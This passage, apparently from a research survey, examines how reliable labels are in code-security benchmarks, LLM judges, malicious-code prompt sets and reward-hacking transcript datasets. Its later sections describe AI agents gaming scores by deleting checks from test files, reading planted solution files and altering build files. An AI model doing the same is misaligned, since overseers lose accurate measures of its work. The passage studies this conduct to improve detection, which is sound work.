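Both conditions sometimes fail. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) compared BaxBench's tests with a new set. They had language models write functional tests and exploits for all 28 scenarios, and their system kept an exploit only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. They then ran both sets on the same model-written programs.

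The two sets of functional tests gave the same verdict on 80.9% of programs. In the four scenarios with the weakest agreement, the researchers found two incorrect BaxBench tests and two ambiguous specifications. One incorrect test sent emails with stray line breaks, which programs that followed the email format's standard rejected. The other read the frame durations of an animated image in the wrong unit and failed nearly every program that set them correctly. In one of the ambiguous cases, the new test was wrong because a line in the specification implied that visitors must log in before they can register. BaxBench may contain more incorrect tests, since the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both sets share.

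The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the old ones, so more than half of the programs they flagged had passed BaxBench. One of the researchers read all 71 new security tests and judged only one unsound. In 11 of the 28 scenarios (39%), the new tests checked for the same weakness more thoroughly. For an image-sharing service, for example, BaxBench uploads one HTML file containing a script, while the new test also uploads two SVG images. In six scenarios (21%), the new tests covered more types of weakness. For a file-search service, for example, both sets try to read files outside the permitted folder, but only the new one tries to insert a system command into the search text.

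Among the 2,227 programs that worked, the new exploits also missed 164 insecure ones that BaxBench had caught. Many of these programs stored passwords in plain text, which BaxBench detects by inspecting the database. A program that passes one set of tests may therefore fail the other, and a program that passes both may still have a flaw that neither covers.

Some "insecure" verdicts are doubtful too. Resource-exhaustion exploits are meant to make a server use too much memory, but any server uses more memory under heavy load, and the specifications set no limit. Von Arx and colleagues found such exploits unreliable in both sets and left them out of their main results. When four people reviewed the new tests for 12 scenarios, at least one of them called every resource-exhaustion exploit unsound. This is hard to reconcile with the first review, which found only one unsound test in 71, unless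 that review was more lenient about these exploits.

Stronger exploits can also change how models compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with a general reminder about security, wrote correct and secure programs for 70% of tasks under BaxBench's tests and 54% under the new ones. GPT-5's score fell only from 52% to 48%, so the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 6. GPT-5 helped write the new exploits, although a separate check found no sign that models did systematically better on tests they had helped build.

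### Strict programs and unfinished tests

A program can fail functional tests because it takes security precautions. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave models a list of security requirements before they wrote code. He developed the source of those requirements himself and generated only one program per task, so his evidence that the requirements improve security is preliminary. His case-by-case records of the failures are more useful to an auditor.

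In one BaxBench run, six programs written with the requirements failed functional tests that their counterparts without the requirements had passed. Two contained coding errors. The other four were stricter than the task required:

- One refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.
- One rejected a login request containing a field that the specification doesn't mention.
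- One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

Whether these verdicts are label errors is debatable. The task set no minimum password length, so a program that demands eight characters adds a rule, while a test that uses five assumes short passwords are allowed. An auditor should count such cases separately and report the score both with and without them. Farinha reran two sets of programs after replacing short passwords, short secrets and invalid card numbers with values that follow published standards. In one web framework, the programs written with the requirements went from one task behind the others (16 against 17) to three ahead (20 against 17). He chose the new values after seeing the results, so the rerun shows how sensitive the score is to them but doesn't settle which programs were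 better.

Strict programs can also prevent a security test from finishing. The program that rejected the extra login field also rejected that field when a security test tried to log in, and the test stopped without a result. In two BaxBench scenarios, the security tests produce a result only if an exploit succeeds, so they can never return "secure".

The benchmark's combined score counts a program as secure unless an exploit succeeded, so it doesn't distinguish an unfinished security test from a failed attack. In the run described above, 17 of the 28 programs written without the requirements counted as correct and secure. Farinha's counts imply that at least three of those 17 had an unfinished security test. Recording "no result" as a separate verdict would avoid this. Yu and colleagues rerun a test after an infrastructure failure instead of giving a verdict.

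The attack rate also falls when servers are unreachable, as happened when Lunghi and colleagues used an analyser's warnings to guide DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Exploits succeeded against 22.2% of its BaxBench programs, down from 32.1%, but the share of programs that were both correct and secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

### Language models as judges of an attack

A program's output doesn't always show whether an attack worked. Suppose an attacker asks two programs for a file outside the permitted folder, and both return nothing. One may have rejected the request, while the other tried to open the file and failed for an unrelated reason. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to tell such cases apart. The judge receives the code, the attack, a trace of which lines ran and the outcome that a secure program must ensure.

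The benchmark has 307 tasks and defines "secure" one attack at a time, so the judge only has to decide whether a particular attack succeeded, not whether the program is secure in general. A program may refuse a suspicious file path or resolve it and check where it leads, and either defence counts if the attack fails. The trace of one program showed it listing the contents of `/usr/bin`, although it had seemed safe because it joined the requested path to the permitted folder with Python's `os.path.join`. That function discards the folder when the requested path is absolute.

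Patir and colleagues labelled 307 test outcomes by hand, and their judge, GPT-5 nano, reached an F1 score of 0.895 against those labels. Two stronger models scored 0.891 and 0.906, so a more capable judge would have made little difference. But about half of the outcomes came from functional tests. On the 153 security outcomes, F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 across four versions of the judge's instructions. F1 was lower on SQL injection and code injection, at about 0.67 to 0.75, but there were only five or six cases of each.

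An LLM judge can also give a verdict without evidence from a run. Farinha tested 59 DualGauge tasks with GPT-4o as the judge, and in two of them the judge passed every security test on code that had not run. An earlier bug in the benchmark's software had a larger effect. It put a line in the wrong place and stopped 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements from starting, yet 44 of the 59 counted as secure, so at least seven must have passed every security test without starting. Fixing the bug raised the number of secure programs from 44 to 46 and the number that were both correct and secure from 11 to 18.

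His records include several other mistakes:

- The judge gave no answer on 12 tests of a program that had correctly rejected an SQL injection, and the benchmark counted them as failures.
- It failed two cryptographic tests on code identical to the code in the comparison program, where the failure was a judging error.
- It twice gave a security requirement's identifier in a code comment as the reason for a pass.
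- It passed a program on a test for endless loops, although the program ran until the benchmark stopped it after 60 seconds.

Missing software can cause wrong verdicts before the judge is involved. Patir and colleagues reviewed 120 failed C++ programs and found that 22 had failed because the test environment lacked a library and two because of faults in the benchmark's own software, so 20% of the failures were not caused by the model's code. *SoK* warns that a judge shown only a single file can also reach a wrong verdict, because it can miss a defence elsewhere in the program.

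### Two experts and one definition of "secure"

The judge for RiskyPy has a harder question to answer, because it must look for any vulnerability that is exploitable in the context of the task. Lunghi and colleagues validated it against the two experts who had agreed on only 33 of 50 programs (66%, a kappa of 0.361). The experts used the same definition as the judge, and the reported figures imply these counts:

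| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The first expert was more lenient in 15 of the 17 disagreements. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time, so random mistakes probably don't explain it.

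Different approval thresholds limit agreement even between people who rank programs identically. Even if the second expert had approved only programs that the first also approved, they would have agreed on only 37 of the 50, for a kappa of 0.51. The definition allows different thresholds because short task descriptions seldom specify who will use the program or where its input comes from, so one reviewer may assume a hostile visitor and another a trusted colleague. This explanation is a guess, since Lunghi and colleagues don't report the experts' reasons. Notes recording those reasons could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

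One expert judged 60% of the 50 programs secure, and the other judged 34% secure. A RiskyPy score is therefore a poor measure of absolute security unless readers know how strict the judge is. Comparisons between models or techniques are more reliable if the same judge scores them all, but the judge's errors may still differ from one model's code to another's.

The judge agreed with the first expert on 74% of programs (kappa 0.463) and with the second on 72% (kappa 0.467). Lunghi and colleagues note that it agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. The judge matched 28 of the 33 labels on which the experts agreed, and on the disputed programs it sided with the first expert nine times and the second eight times. The comparison is therefore weaker support for the judge than it seems, because tossing a coin for the disputed programs would have produced almost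 the same result.

No judge could have done much better against these labels. On a disputed program, any verdict matches one expert and contradicts the other. A judge that matched all 33 undisputed labels would therefore average 83% agreement with the two experts, whether its verdicts on the disputed programs were all right or all wrong. If the experts were right wherever they agreed, the actual judge's accuracy on the 50 programs could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. That range would be just as wide for a better judge, so narrowing it requires better reference labels. To get them, the experts could write rules for the disputed cases and label them again, or try to exploit the programs.

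### Auditing a verdict

The procedure is the same for security tests and LLM judges:

1. Separate the grader's passes, failures and unfinished tests, and draw a random sample from each.
2. Run each program and its tests again in a fresh environment.
3. Try to exploit the program by hand.
4. Write a reason note for the verdict.
5. Sort the notes on wrong verdicts with a codebook.

The auditor should sample passing and failing verdicts separately, aiming for about 100 of each, because one kind may be rare. If 90% of programs pass, a random sample of 100 verdicts will contain only about ten failures, too few to estimate how often a failing verdict is wrong.

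A second run reveals verdicts that depend on timing or a faulty setup. Yu and colleagues got identical verdicts on all 145 of their tasks only after stabilising the start-up scripts for three of them. If a language model gave the verdict, the auditor should also rerun the judge on the saved output from the original run. Removing the comments from the code before rerunning the judge would show whether it had relied on them.

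If the benchmark recorded a pass, the reviewer should start the manual exploit with the benchmark's own attack, use the logs to confirm that it reached the code it was meant to test, and then try other inputs, entry points and user accounts. If the benchmark recorded a failure, the reviewer should repeat the successful attack and check whether it did anything an attacker shouldn't be able to do. The reviewer should not be shown the benchmark's verdict until they have reached their own, although it will often be obvious from the logs.

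If the reviewer can't break in, they should list what they tried in the note and write "no exploit found", because another attack might still work. In *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model attacked a program that used the email library nodemailer and ruled it secure. Every address it tried had a closing quotation mark directly before the @ sign. The researchers overturned the verdict because adding a space after the quotation mark sent the email to the wrong place.

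A useful reason note includes the evidence, such as "The pass is wrong because the test attacks only while logged out. I logged in as a second user and changed the first user's account." The table lists five starting codes.

| Code | Wrong verdict it causes | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack too weak | "Secure" | The test's attacks fail, but another attack within the label's claim succeeds | The calculator that blocks only `__import__` |
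| Attack never reached the code | "Secure" | Something stopped the attack before it could test the defence | A security test that can't log in |
| Unstated requirement | "Incorrect" or "insecure" | The test demands something a competent developer couldn't infer from the task | The password `pass1` |
| Environment failure | Any | The program or test didn't run as intended | A missing C++ library |
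| Judge misread the code | "Secure" or "insecure" | The judge had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | An identifier in a comment taken as proof of a defence |

More than one code may apply to the same case. For example, when the judge passed programs that had never started, the environment had failed and the judge had ignored the failure.

Two sets of notes suggest that these codes would cover most errors. Wang and colleagues sorted 179 wrong verdicts from security tests for tasks built from commits that fixed vulnerabilities. Developers' own tests wrongly accepted 30 vulnerable programs, 23 of them because the test tried too few inputs or checked only one path through the code. Farinha examined 17 DualGauge programs that had become secure under his requirements but failed functional tests. He attributed 11 of the failures to details missing from the task description, four to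 the environment and two to mistakes by the model. He assigned the causes alone and marked four as only probable, so a second reviewer might assign them differently.

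## Labels on malicious-code prompts and on agent transcripts

Some safety labels mark a prompt as a request for malicious code, which a model should refuse. Others mark an agent's transcript as containing reward hacking, or gaming the score. Neither kind describes the security of code, and no fixing commit or exploit can confirm it, so a reviewer has to judge the request or the agent's actions.

### Who labelled the prompts

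Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts released between 2023 and 2025. None of them came with a measure of how well raters agreed on the refusal labels. The review sorts nine of the thirteen by where their labels came from:

- The authors' own judgement: AdvBench, CIRCLE and JailbreakBench.
- The origin of the material, or an automatic outside check: MCGMark, RedCode and Scam2Prompt.
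- Classifiers, LLM judges or other automated scoring: CySecBench, MOCHA and JAWS-Bench.

This grouping mixes two labels that an auditor should keep apart, one on the prompt ("malicious") and one on the model's answer ("refused"). A single author wrote and labelled CIRCLE's prompts, but a program scores the answers from records of what the code did. The nearest thing to an accuracy check in the thirteen also covers answers, and doesn't test whether the prompts are labelled correctly. Three experts labelled 300 answers for MalwareBench, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with them about 80% of the time, while two other models agreed 67% and 69% of the time.

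MCGMark's labels most resemble those from fixing commits. Most of its 406 prompts derive from code in malware repositories, and the label is based on where the code was found. These repositories can contain harmless parts, such as an installer or a logging function, just as a fixing commit can contain harmless edits.

ASTRA is the only collection with a written reason for each prompt's label. The system that wrote the prompts also wrote the reasons, so a reviewer can't treat them as independent evidence for the labels.

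The 1,559 prompts in Scam2Prompt are innocent requests from a developer's point of view, and the harm is in the answers, which contained links to scam sites. The correct response is to write the program without the link, and a refusal would fail an ordinary user. Labeling the prompts "malicious request" would therefore be wrong, and the label has to go on the answer.

### Labels inherited from a whole collection

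AdvBench has 520 harmful requests on subjects including malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Suppose a benchmark builder reuses it and labels every prompt "request for malicious code". *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides figures for estimating how many of those labels would be wrong. Young and Moody had five language models from different companies classify 3,133 prompts from four collections as requests for either working code or knowledge, such as an explanation or a plan, and used the majority verdict as each prompt's label.

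| Collection | Prompts classified | Ask for code | Ask for knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 |
| MalwareBench, before rewording as jailbreaks | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| CySecBench, after a keyword filter | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 130 | 390 |

The inherited label would be wrong for 75% of the prompts in AdvBench and 62% of those in the filtered CySecBench. The builder has assigned a property of the collection to every prompt, much as Big-Vul's rule assigns a property of a commit to each of its functions. Reusing a collection therefore causes the same kind of error as unrelated edits do in a commit. Labeling each prompt individually avoids this kind of error. AdvBench's original label, "harmful", may still be right for all 520 prompts, because the error arises only when the definition changes.

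The mixture also affects scores. In an unpublished comparison that Young and Moody describe in their review, thirteen coding models refused requests for harmful knowledge more often than requests for harmful code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model that refuses 90% of the knowledge requests and 50% of the code requests would refuse 80% of AdvBench as a whole, and that score would greatly overstate how often it refuses to write malware.

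After final quality checks, the prompt bank contains 1,554 requests for code. The five judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.876. This figure excludes the 645 prompts on which at least one judge gave no valid answer, so it may be too high if judges failed more often on difficult prompts. Young and Moody also did not have people label a sample for comparison, although their review lists the lack of human baselines as a main weakness of the field.

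A larger gap is that the judges decided only whether a prompt asks for code, not whether it is malicious. The "malicious" label comes from the four collections in the bank. This matters most for CySecBench, which was generated by language models and, according to Young and Moody, consists largely of knowledge questions, some as harmless as a request for a well-known public list of common web flaws. The keyword filter was meant to remove prompts that do not ask for code, but a harmless request for a script would pass both the filter and the judges.

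### Transcripts written to contain a hack

Deshpande and colleagues took the initial labels for TRACE, their set of 517 synthetic transcripts, from the instructions used to generate each transcript. They gave a coding agent a description of one kind of reward hack and asked it to write a realistic conversation containing that hack. For the 249 benign transcripts, they asked for work that avoids a particular hack but takes some thought to recognise as honest. The instruction is therefore a proxy for what the transcript contains, and the label is wrong whenever the agent wrote something else.

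Three engineers reviewed the transcripts and independently recorded whether each was realistic, whether it contained a hack, what kind of hack it was, and how hard the hack was to detect. About 81% of the candidate transcripts passed, which implies that roughly 120 were rejected. The pass rate doesn't measure label accuracy, since a transcript could presumably fail for being unrealistic even if its label was right.

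Deshpande and colleagues quote a kappa of 0.82 beside the acceptance rate, but their results table lists that figure for agreement on the type of hack. Kappa is 0.776 for whether a hack exists at all, which is the label most users of TRACE need. Both figures are respectable, but the reviewers rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as making code needlessly complex to satisfy a metric, so the remaining transcripts probably overrepresent clear cases. PrimeVul's strict rules similarly favored clear cases of vulnerabilities.

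Some borderline cases raise questions about how to define a hack. In some transcripts the user accepts the agent's shortcut, and models asked to detect hacks often took this as proof that nothing was wrong. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. TRACE counts these cases as hacks, but a reviewer could reasonably ask whether an agent has gamed anything if it takes a shortcut openly and with the user's approval.

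### Merging labels by fixed rules

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets, including TRACE, into one benchmark of 92,761 rows. Each label is either copied from its source or derived from the source's data by a fixed rule, with no relabelling by hand. For MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluator METR, a run counts as "hacking" if it has any of four source labels (such as "sabotage" or "hardcoded solution"), and as clean only if METR labelled it exactly "normal".

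The merged labels therefore vary in quality. The main experiments used 5,021 items from six sources:

| Check on the source's labels | Sources | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | School of Reward Hacks, Matonski | 2,146 |
| None | Jozdien | 1,605 |
| People | TRACE, MALT | 936 |
| Fixed rule | Countdown-Code | 334 |

People had checked the labels for fewer than a fifth of the items. Because the sources are this uneven, an audit needs to sample each one separately.

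The labeling rule for Countdown-Code is the easiest to examine. The task asks a model to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model can also edit the file that tests its answer. Quan and colleagues label a transcript "hacking" if and only if the edited test file is missing one particular expression, which is part of the check that the answer uses the given numbers.

This rule has real strengths. It gives the same verdict every time, costs almost nothing to apply, and depends on what happened to the test rather than on the model's account of it. Deleting that check also does weaken the test. But the rule could be wrong in at least two ways:

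- The expression is still in the file, but the model has disabled the check by other means. The label "clean" is then false.
- The model has rewritten the check in an equivalent form. The expression is gone, but the test is as strict as before, so the label "hacking" is false.

In a third case, a model might delete the check and still submit a valid answer. The label then depends on the definition, because the model tampered with the test but gained nothing. Running the saved answer against the original test file would identify these cases.

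Quan and colleagues do not report how often any of this happens. Their results suggest it is rare, since the four strongest models with complete results agreed with the rule on 98% to 100% of the transcripts. The evidence would be stronger if the models could not see the edited test, because they may be reacting to the same missing line as the rule. Reading all 334 test files by hand would take a day or two and would show how often it happens.

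The same four models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources, possibly because MALT and TRACE transcripts are much longer and involve tools. Quan and colleagues caution that noisy labels can make a source look harder than it is, but that seems unlikely here because these are the two sources whose labels people had checked.

### What a transcript leaves out

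A transcript records what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected its score. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently reviewed 456 transcripts selected from more than 31,000 public agent runs, along with the task files, the grader's code and the record of the reward. They found reward hacking in 314 of the transcripts (69%), but the sample was not random, so this figure does not estimate how common reward hacking is. Zheng and colleagues promise a figure for the annotators' agreement before disagreements were settled, but do not give one.

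They then tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels using only the task description, the transcript and the final result. The model was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs as hacks. The last two percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 hacks and 40 honest runs.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the transcript does not contain enough information. But a model that was only guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced sample, and would score this low only about 1% of the time if the 80 cases were independent. Something other than missing information probably pushed the model towards wrong answers, perhaps a different idea of what counts as hacking. The result is good evidence that this model's verdicts cannot replace the annotators', but weaker evidence that no reader could do better from the same text.

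Other transcripts are easier to judge. Quan and colleagues could test five models on both MALT and TRACE, and from the transcripts alone these models were right 76% to 83% of the time on the two combined. TRACE is easier partly because its builders screened candidates for whether a reader could detect the hack.

BenchShield's own method, which adds records from the system running the benchmark, was right in 96% of the 126 runs on which it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict on another 18, so it was right in 84% of all 144 runs. The transcript-only test used different runs, so the gap between 36% and 96% does not measure the value of the extra records. The records help an auditor most when a transcript shows a suspicious action with no visible result. In one run, an agent tried to alter stored build files and then gave up, and only the submission record could show that the alteration never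 reached the grader.

### Environments with planted shortcuts

A benchmark builder can avoid much of this investigation by deciding in advance what will count as a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games and planted shortcuts in it, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's rules. The software records a hack whenever the agent uses a shortcut. Across twelve models, agents did so in an average of 17% of runs.

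These labels are almost free of error if they mean "used a planted shortcut", but they are less reliable as labels for reward hacking. An agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted will count as clean, much as a function with an unreported flaw counts as "not vulnerable". Opening the solution file counts as a hack, even though the game's instructions don't forbid reading files and, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may open files out of curiosity. They also acknowledge that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Such accidents may partly explain why models triggered the planted bugs in 35% of runs but read the solution file in only 13%.

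Roth and colleagues cite repetition as evidence of intent, since a model that has used a shortcut once almost always uses it again. But an agent that believed it was allowed to use the file would do the same. Their experiment with stricter instructions is more persuasive. When the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, the models hacked less often but did not stop, and in those runs an agent could hardly have thought the shortcut was allowed.

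The method works only for new runs, so it can't check the labels on existing transcripts. Roth and colleagues leave coding tasks to future work.

### Adapting the hand review

Most of the hand review stays the same, from drawing the sample to settling disagreements. Hiding the labels is easier for prompts than for vulnerable functions, because JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar subject, and an auditor can mix the harmless requests into the sample.

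The definitions need more work. A reviewer can check whether a function writes past the end of a buffer, but cannot determine why an anonymous user wants a port scanner, which both administrators and attackers use. The rules below could settle such questions before the review starts.

| Question | Label | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is a dual-use request malicious? | Prompt | Only if its wording gives a harmful purpose or an unwilling target; otherwise record "dual use" |
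| Does a claimed good purpose excuse a request? | Prompt | Not if the requested program would do harm whoever ran it |
| Does a request for an explanation count? | Prompt | Record code and knowledge separately |
| Was the shortcut forbidden? | Transcript | Yes, if the instructions ruled it out or a competent developer would have known that it defeated the task |
| Does the user's approval matter? | Transcript | Only if the user knew what the agent had done |
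| Does the agent have to intend it? | Transcript | Label the action, and record any evidence of intent separately |
| Does a failed attempt count? | Transcript | Record the attempt, its success and its effect on the score separately |

Existing datasets differ on how to label unsuccessful attempts. BenchShield reports a violation when an agent attempts a forbidden route, even if its score does not change. Quan and colleagues kept 41 failed attempts from the CheatBench dataset but left them out of both the "hacking" and "clean" classes. The same transcript could therefore be a positive example in one benchmark and in neither class in another, and both benchmarks could be correct under their own definitions.

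## Auditing at scale with agents and program execution

Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions. At that pace, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to check the 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable" in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by reading alone. To run the code as well, a reviewer has to recover an old version of the program, find the libraries it needs, write a harness (a small program that calls the code under test) and search for an input that triggers the flaw. The harness alone typically takes several hours, according to documentation from OSS-Fuzz, Google's software-testing service, cited in *VulValidate*. Hand audits have therefore mostly stopped at 50 to 100 functions per dataset.

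To check more labels, a language model can read each item and give an opinion, which costs cents, or an agent can build the program and attack it, which costs more but leaves evidence that others can rerun. In VulValidate, an agent ran code for all 35,849 functions and spent about 20 minutes on each. This cost about $60,000 in total, or $1.70 per label.

### VulValidate's six stages

The agent was Claude Opus 5.0, working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It handled each label in six stages:

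1. **Rebuild the old version.** The agent checks the listed fixing commit against the program's history, takes the version just before it, and recreates the original software environment. It also compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original, in case the copy is incomplete.
2. **Plan.** It reads the diff and the surrounding code, then writes down the suspected cause, the disputed line, the conditions an attacker would need and a suitable oracle. An oracle is a check that can recognise a particular kind of failure, such as a sanitizer for memory errors.
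3. **Construct a trigger.** It runs an attack and sees how far it got. If the function never ran, the agent changes the input or the entry point. If the function ran but the disputed line did not, it changes the triggering conditions. If the line ran but the oracle could not have seen a failure, it changes the oracle.
4. **Run both versions.** It runs the successful attack on the vulnerable and fixed versions with the same harness, input and settings, and traces any failure back to the labelled function.
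5. **Preserve the evidence.** It saves the source code, inputs, logs and failed attempts, then repeats the experiment in a fresh environment.
6. **Decide.** It assigns one of four outcomes.

The agent can attack the whole program through its public interface or extract the function and call it from a harness. Extraction is useful when the full program won't build, but the harness must keep any safeguards the real program applies. A harness can also cause the failure itself. In the agent's first attempt on the Zstandard overflow, the harness performed the invalid write, and no library code ran. The sanitizer's report located the fault in the harness file, and the agent tried again.

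### Why a failed attack proves little

The four outcomes are:

- **Confirmed:** a saved input makes the complete original function cause a real defect or security violation.
- **Label correction:** the attack finds no such defect, passes seven checks, and the source code explains why the label is wrong.
- **Attacked but undecided:** the agent ran an attack, but the evidence supports neither verdict.
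- **Not successfully measured:** the agent never got a usable run.

An attack can fail because the function is safe or because the agent tried the wrong thing. The Zstandard overflow happens only when the buffer is exactly full, and without a sanitizer the stray byte causes no crash or error message. An agent that tried other buffer sizes, or only watched for crashes, would have missed it. The seven checks rule out the most obvious mistakes of this kind as the reason an attack failed.

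| Check | Required evidence | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Measured execution | A replay script, exit codes and complete logs | The program never ran properly |
| Function execution | A trace showing that the labelled function ran | The attack stopped before reaching it |
| Attack input | A saved input aimed at the suspected flaw | The input was irrelevant |
| Oracle relevance | A reason why the oracle could detect this flaw | The flaw occurred unseen |
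| Search scope | The inputs and entry points tried, and why the search stopped | A brief search passes for a thorough one |
| Source completeness | A comparison with the full original function | The dataset's copy omits the faulty line |
| Patch execution | A count showing that the disputed line or branch ran | The function ran but skipped the relevant part |

Passing all seven checks is not enough without an explanation from the source code. For `count_users`, an auditor could fill the database with hostile names, run the changed line and see no injection. The explanation would be that the query is fixed and includes no text from a visitor.

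Even then, the evidence rules out only the suspected flaw, and only under the tested conditions. The corrected datasets still label these functions "not vulnerable", though some may contain a different flaw that nobody looked for.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Two of VulValidate's authors reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions without being told what the agent had decided. The table shows how often they judged that the evidence supported the agent's decision.

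| Dataset | Confirmations supported | Corrections supported |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 92.0% of 100 | 99.0% of 100 |
| PrimeVul | 91.0% of 100 | 92.6% of 81 |
| DiverseVul | 90.0% of 100 | 98.0% of 100 |

At these rates, about 1,900 of the 20,500 confirmations in the full datasets would fail the same review, but only about 95 of the 6,800 corrections would. The released data exclude the 27 unsupported confirmations that the reviewers found, but probably still include most of the others. In about three quarters of the unsupported confirmations, the problem would be insufficient evidence rather than a contradicted verdict. In one contradicted PrimeVul confirmation, the fault occurred in a caller before the labelled function received the disputed input.

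The review was a weaker test than "blinded" suggests. The reviewers saw the agent's logs, and a sanitizer report often reveals the verdict. They also judged the evidence the agent had collected, so they could miss a flaw that a different attack would have exposed. Each decision came from a single run, so nobody knows how often a second run would reach the same verdict.

Comparison with earlier human labels avoids some of these problems, because those reviewers worked independently of the agent.

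| Comparison | Functions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, Big-Vul | 92 | 77.2% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, DiverseVul | 87 | 78.2% | 0.50 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues, Big-Vul | 63 | 68.2% | 0.36 |
| The two human teams, Big-Vul | 70 | 77.1% | 0.55 |

On Big-Vul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. Agreement between the human teams is a modest standard because they used different rules. The comparison also omits functions on which the agent reached no decision.

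In 17 of its 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on Big-Vul, the agent accepted any real defect in the function, while they required it to contain the reported security flaw. If the agent had applied their rule and reversed all 17 verdicts, agreement would have risen to 88 of 92.

For a benchmark such as SusVibes, which builds its tasks from commits that fix vulnerabilities, the stricter rule is usually right because the security tests check for the reported vulnerability.

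One disagreement is harder to explain. Both human teams called one Big-Vul function vulnerable, but the agent rejected the label after a test for memory leaks found none. The same test did detect a deliberate leak. *VulValidate* records the disagreement without resolving it.

### Audits in which a model only reads

In *CleanVul*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to filter unrelated changes out of vulnerability-fixing commits. The model read each changed function with the commit message and other context, and simple rules removed further unrelated changes. The share of "vulnerable" labels that were correct rose from 28.7% to 90.6%.

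They had first sorted 136 changes that came from supposed vulnerability-fixing commits but fixed no vulnerability. Of these, 41% concerned tests and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. One commit came up in a keyword search because its message mentioned an "attack", but it changed the rules of a computer game. A model that reads the message can easily catch this kind of mistake.

CleanVul's 90.6% accuracy covers only the labels that its filter kept, and the filter may have reached that figure partly by discarding real vulnerabilities. The method's best F1 score for identifying relevant changes was 0.82, so it made a fair number of mistakes. PrimeVul's NVD rule reached 92%, not the 86% that Li and colleagues cite, which is the figure for PrimeVul's single-function rule. CleanVul's labels are therefore about as accurate as PrimeVul's. Its main advantage is that it also works on fixes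 without an NVD entry.

*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* audited 15,556 CVEs with a system that was not trained on NVD labels, because a model trained on them would learn to repeat their mistakes. One component predicted the type of flaw from the code, patch and reports, and another judged whether the NVD's label was exact, defensible or contradicted by the evidence. Half of the labels matched the prediction exactly and another 31% were defensible alternatives, so treating every mismatch as an error would have greatly exaggerated the number of wrong labels.

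The system flagged 564 labels as contradicted, and human reviewers confirmed that 434 of them (77%) were wrong. The total number of wrong labels could be much higher, because the reviewers checked only flagged labels. Even if they checked 100 of the other 14,992 and found no mistakes, up to about 440 of those could still be wrong at 95% confidence.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that audits whole benchmarks. It reads each task's instructions, environment and tests, and must cite files as evidence for each problem it reports. It found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks. In SeCodePLT, which tests secure coding, it flagged 176 of the 200 tasks it examined.

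That 88% is a good reason to check SeCodePLT by hand, but it is not a measured error rate. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. Precision may be lower on security benchmarks, because the auditor checks whether the prompt contains enough information to pass the tests. Many security tasks deliberately leave out the security requirement, so the auditor could flag them as defective even when they work as intended.

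The audit also misses problems. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. With access to records of earlier agent runs, the auditor fully identified 14 and partly identified three more. Without such records, it found defects of any severity in 24 of the 89 tasks, while Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28.

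Several models together can find more issues than one. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models audit 50 biology tasks for less than $15. Experts had independently corrected 24 issues in these tasks. The best single model found 13 of them and the five together found 20, but pooling also increased the number of reports from 66 to 383. People had to sort through the extra reports, which took less than an hour.

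An auditor can flag a defective task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) tested models on defects that benchmark builders had acknowledged. Counting any flag as a success overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. When models also had to identify the correct cause, recall was between 35% and 60%.

### Correct verdicts with invented reasons

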